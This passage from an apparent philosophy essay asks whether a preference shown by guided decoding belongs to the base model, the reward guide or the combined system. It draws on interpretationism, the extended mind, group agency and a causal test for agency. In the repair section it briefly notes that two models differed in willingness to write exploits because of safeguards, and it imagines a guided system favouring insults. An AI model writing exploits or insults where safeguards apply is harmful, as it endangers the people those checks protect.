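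The argument from identical outputs also doesn't apply to the combined score. Moving an arbitrary function f from the reward to the base model leaves the text unchanged because whatever is subtracted from the reward is added to β log π0, and the sum stays the same. For all four film reviewers in that comparison, the combined score is 0.51 higher for praise than for criticism. Readers can therefore infer the combined ranking from the text, but not how much each part contributes to it. This is the best mathematical argument for treating the whole system as the owner.

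This argument would apply to any probability distribution, because every distribution maximises some objective of this form. A loaded die that lands on six half the time maximises the average logarithm of its own probabilities plus entropy, but nobody thinks the die prefers sixes. The mathematics establishes a preference only in the sense that the outputs follow a pattern.

### Preferences that explain behaviour

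The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" offers a way to separate dice from agents. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, summarise it as the view that we can usefully understand an agent's behaviour as trying to optimise an objective. A closely related position is interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This gives a short argument for the combined system:

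1. A system has a preference if attributing that preference to it explains its behaviour well.
2. The combined ranking explains guided text better than the base model's ranking or the guide's.
3. The combined system therefore has the preference.

The second premise is true in the A, B and C example. Under greedy decoding, someone who uses the combined ranking predicts every choice correctly, and someone who uses either part's ranking alone is always wrong.

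The first premise is harder to defend. DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* argues that interpretationism attributes mental states to too many artificial systems, and the loaded die seems to be an example of this problem. The usual answer is that a good explanation has to do more than restate the odds. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how Goldstein and Lederman, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), look for entities whose behaviour we can predict from coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. The die fails this test because attributing a "desire" for sixes to it only lets us predict how often it rolls sixes. A guided reviewer does better, since the description "it favours praise, in fluent English" helps us predict its responses to thousands of prompts.

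Whether to describe the combined system as a whole depends on what one wants to predict. If the operator never changes the arrangement, the combined ranking is all a reader needs. If the operator doubles λ or replaces the base model, a reader who knows the base model and the reward separately can calculate the new ranking, which can't be done from the old ranking alone. Interpretationism therefore supports treating the combined system as the owner as long as the arrangement stays fixed.

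Other philosophers ask for more than predictable behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a system's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act. Guided decoding is unusually transparent about such representations. At every token, the program adds the guide's scores to the base model's logits. The resulting list of numbers represents the combined ranking of tokens and determines the choice, and it is in neither network. The program contains no such list for finished texts, though. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, would give the list less weight, because they consider it too fragile to read beliefs and desires off a model's internals without grounding the interpretation in behaviour.

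*AI Wellbeing* (2025) offers a precedent for attributing desires to a language model together with the program around it. It considers "language agents", in which a program gives a language model a list of goals and a running record of observations. One such agent, from a simulation by Park and colleagues, started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. On a dispositional view of desire, whether the agent wants the party depends on everything it is disposed to do, and those dispositions depend on the stored goal as well as the language model. Park's agents also took their goals into account when deciding whether to attend to a new observation. A typical guide affects only the next token or block, so its reward has a much narrower role than the goal of planning a party.

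### Notebooks

The idea that a whole can have what its parts lack is older than language models. In John Searle's Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) compares the room to a language model and recalls the "system reply", in which an observer who considers the whole room, rather than the person inside, will find at least proficiency in Chinese. The paper extends the point to a person who has memorised all the instructions. In guided decoding, the counterpart to this person is a network that developers fine-tune to imitate guided text. If we would say that this network prefers praise, it is odd to deny the same preference to the pair of models it learned from merely because they are stored in two files.

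Andy Clark and David Chalmers make a similar move in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their character Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while his counterpart Inga remembers it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If something outside the head does a job that we would count as thinking if it happened inside, it is part of a person's thinking.
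2. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga.
3. Otto therefore believes that the museum is at that address even before he looks it up, and the notebook contains part of his belief.

In the ideal case, a guide has the same effect on the text as fine-tuning but leaves the weights unchanged. By the first premise, anyone who attributes a preference to the tuned network should also attribute it to the base model and guide together. The guide is even more reliably available than Otto's notebook, because the program consults it at every token or block. However, Clark and Chalmers also mention that Otto endorsed his notes when he wrote them, and a base model has never endorsed its guide.

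Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reply that being coupled to a thinking system is different from being part of one. A pencil doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 just because a mathematician is using it. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from the connection alone, but the argument about Otto also relies on a similarity of function, so the remaining disagreement is about how similar the functions have to be. Adams and Aizawa require the external part to have meaning of its own, rather than meaning that people have given it. Ink in a notebook doesn't meet this requirement, and a reward model's scores arguably don't either, since they stand for helpfulness only because people labelled the training data.

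The comparison with Otto is also weak if the base model is a pure predictor with no preferences about the world, because the guide then has no mind to extend. Otto has beliefs and desires with or without his notebook. The comparison is stronger when the base model is already a chatbot with preferences from its own training.

### Committees

A committee is a closer comparison, because none of its members has to be the mind that the others extend. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that groups can hold attitudes that their members don't. Suppose three critics agree to give a film a prize only if the acting, the script and the photography are all good. Each critic finds fault with a different one. If they vote on the three questions separately, each quality gets two votes out of three, so the committee awards the prize although every critic opposes it. List and Pettit's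 argument has three steps:

1. A group can reach judgements, by a procedure it has adopted, that none of its members accepts.
2. If the group acts on these judgements and keeps them consistent over time, we explain its actions best by attributing the judgements to the group.
3. Groups can therefore have attitudes of their own.

A guided system can meet the first condition over a whole text, but not at a single token. Suppose half of reviews open with the plot and half with the acting, and the guide gives both openings the same score. The program multiplies in the weights at each step, and the guide scores the finished reviews as follows.

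| Review | Base model | Guide's final score | Guided system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot, plain praise | 25% | 4 | 25% |
| Plot, praise with a joke | 25% | 4 | 25% |
| Acting, praise | 20% | 3 | 40% |
| Acting, criticism | 30% | 0.5 | 10% |

The base model writes plain praise for the plot more often than praise for the acting, and the guide also scores it higher, yet the guided system writes praise for the acting more often. This happens because praise for the plot comes in two equally good versions that compete with each other, while praise for the acting competes only with criticism. Neither the base model nor the guide has the combined system's preference.

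But this preference comes from inexact sampling. If the guide's scores for the openings were consistent with its final scores, plain praise for the plot would rise to 36% and praise for the acting would be 22%. Exact sampling multiplies each text's base probability by its final weight, so it can't reverse a ranking that the base model and the guide share.

That complicates the comparison with List and Pettit, whose second step requires the group to keep its judgements consistent. A committee can notice that a prize conflicts with its other decisions and reconsider, but an ordinary guided decoder has no step that compares its scores and corrects them. One could even object that inconsistent prefix scores leave the combined system with no stable ranking.

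The objection goes too far, because even an inconsistent guide produces a ranking of finished texts, and that ranking stays the same until the operator changes the settings. The ranking may be too irregular to sum up as a simple desire, which counts against it by Goldstein and Lederman's standard. It also belongs to the whole system, including the decoding procedure, not just to the two networks.

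An experiment by Liu and colleagues in *Don't throw away your value model!* shows how much the procedure can matter. Before writing each token, the tree search that turned "bad" into "person" repeats four steps many times:

1. It follows the tree of possible continuations to one that it hasn't explored. At each branch it takes the token with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus. The bonus is larger for tokens that the language model considers probable and smaller for those the search has already visited often.
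2. It adds the most probable next tokens as new branches.
3. The value model scores the new prefix.
4. The program uses this score to update the estimates along the path.

The system then picks a token according to how often the search visited it, a count that neither model outputs. When Liu and colleagues instead used the same value model to pick the best of 50 texts from the same language model, the share with the desired sentiment rose little or not at all, whereas the search raised it substantially. Both methods used the same two models, so at least in this task, most of the effect comes from how the models are combined.

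### One mind or two

If the combined system owns the preference, it should be plausible to count that system as one thing. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the systems we talk to as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-desires", which we attribute on the basis of behaviour without settling whether they are genuine desires. He identifies the quasi-agent with a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware.

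According to Beckmann and Butlin, one of Chalmers's requirements is that the thing we talk to actually produces the outputs. The base model alone doesn't meet this requirement in a guided conversation. Chalmers's account also lets the same quasi-agent continue when a company switches models mid-conversation. If a quasi-agent can pass from one model to another, it could presumably also include a base model and a guide working together.

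Beckmann and Butlin prefer to draw the boundary more narrowly, counting one model's run through one conversation as the individual, even when another model takes over. They argue that the hidden states a language model stores for each token connect the stages of a conversation much more richly than the transcript does. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such connections, each carrying 128 numbers.

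By this standard, a base model and its guide look like two individuals. Usually the base model gets back only the chosen token, which carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A guide that reads the base model's hidden states receives much more information than that, but it doesn't send any more back.

Turning the guide on halfway through a conversation raises the further problem of whether the same individual continues. Beckmann and Butlin compare sudden changes in a chatbot's character to the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. We usually think of Gage as one person who changed. The base model keeps its stored hidden states when the guide comes on, so here too it is natural to describe one individual whose behaviour has changed, rather than a new one that starts with somebody else's memories. The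 comparison is imperfect because the rod changed Gage's brain permanently, whereas the operator can switch off the guide.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives an account more favourable to joint ownership. It compares a conversation with a chatbot to a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which two players sustain their characters by modelling each other's minds. On this view, a character can have beliefs and desires that emerge from the interaction. Guided decoding only partly fits this account, because the modelling goes one way. A value function learns how the base model tends to finish a text, but the base model doesn't learn how the value function scores one and only receives the words it helped to choose.

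### Would the system act differently?

None of these arguments shows that the combination pursues a goal. Kenton and colleagues propose a causal test in which an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse on an icy track goes right because the cheese is usually there. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it changes direction. A rock the right size to block a pipe won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

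The formal version treats the rules that govern the mouse's choice, the ice and the cheese as variables. The experimenter changes one rule at a time and holds the others fixed. A choice counts as a decision if its rule responds to changes in the other rules and stops responding once the choice no longer affects anything. To test whether the mouse values its position for its own sake, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse is. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, it valued its position only as a way of getting cheese.

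The same test applies to the film reviewer. Suppose the guided system picks only the first word and a new writer finishes the review. This writer reverses the usual chances of a positive review, so that "dull" leads to praise 90% of the time and "superb" only 10%, with "fine" still at 50%. The table shows the results at λ = 4 with this writer.

| System | "dull" | "fine" | "superb" | Positive reviews |
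|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 62% |
| Fixed guide | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 24% |
| Guide retrained on the new writer | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 85% |
| Search through the new writer's endings | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 85% |

The fixed guide fails, just as it did when its base model changed.

Retraining the guide produces the right adaptation, but the system that adapts includes more than the base model and its guide. Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone altered the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They conclude that the thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it, and they say the same of most networks trained by reinforcement learning once training has ended. By this reasoning, a guide that developers retrain for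 each environment is part of an agent that includes the developers.

The search adapts without retraining. In the last row, the program samples many complete endings from the new writer and uses their average rewards as the values. The search also passes the check for a real decision. If the writer ignored the first word and praised every second film, all three values would be 0.5, and the program would leave the base model's probabilities unchanged. A fixed guide would keep raising the probability of "superb" even though the first word had no effect on the reward.

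Real searches adapt less than this ideal one. To save time, Liu and colleagues' program scores unfinished texts with its value model instead of completing them. It could respond to a change within the few tokens its tree covers, but beyond that it would rely on what the value model had learned earlier. A search over texts also can't detect a change outside the texts. If the studio withdrew any film that got a positive review, as in the earlier test, the reward model would score praise the same as before.

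The test supports a common objection to the combined system, that reweighting the next token is too shallow for agency. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes, without consciousness or intelligence. A value function also summarises a long future in a single number, so a one-step rule can take later consequences into account. But the summary is fixed, and the table shows what happens when it goes out of date. One-step guidance can give the whole system an output pattern, but to pursue a goal the system needs something that recalculates the consequences.

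Passing the test still doesn't settle whether the owner is the whole system or a part of it. Kenton and colleagues apply the test to an actor-critic system, in which a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor chooses actions based on those predictions. This resembles a guide and the program that follows it. A detailed model of the system has two agents, because the actor aims for actions the critic rates highly and the critic aims for accurate predictions. A model with fewer variables has one agent, which aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate and say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables are included.

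The test can also merge things that are clearly separate. When a human and a robot share a goal, it assigns all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues treat as an error to fix. The test might likewise count a base model and a guide as one agent because they were trained on the same preferences, so this result wouldn't show that they are one.

### Repair and responsibility

Treating the whole system as the owner also has a practical drawback. If a guided system favours insults, "the system prefers insults" may be true, but an engineer still needs to know which part to fix. The base model may write little else, the guide may have learned a bad reward, or an otherwise sound guide may be scoring unfinished text inconsistently. Fable and Mythos differed in their willingness to write exploits because of the safeguards, not the weights, so retraining the weights would have been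 the wrong fix.

The actor-critic case suggests in reply that the coarse and detailed descriptions can both be right. We can say that a company broke a contract and still ask which department was at fault. But Kenton and colleagues show that a poor choice of description can mislead. If we model only the critic as an agent, the system appears to have no incentive to influence the world, because the critic's only objective is accurate prediction. Modelling the whole system as a single agent correctly shows that it does have this incentive. Someone who described a guided system only by its parts could make the same mistake and conclude that nothing in it favours insults, because the base model just predicts text and the guide scores it.

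The combined description can also obscure people's responsibility. An operator who chose the guide might say that the system preferred the insult, without mentioning that choice. Even when the output is the system's own compromise, someone decided how much each part would count. In the A, B and C example, B is the most likely choice when λ is between 0.16 and 6.2, but an operator can make C the most likely by raising λ above that range, or A by lowering it below.
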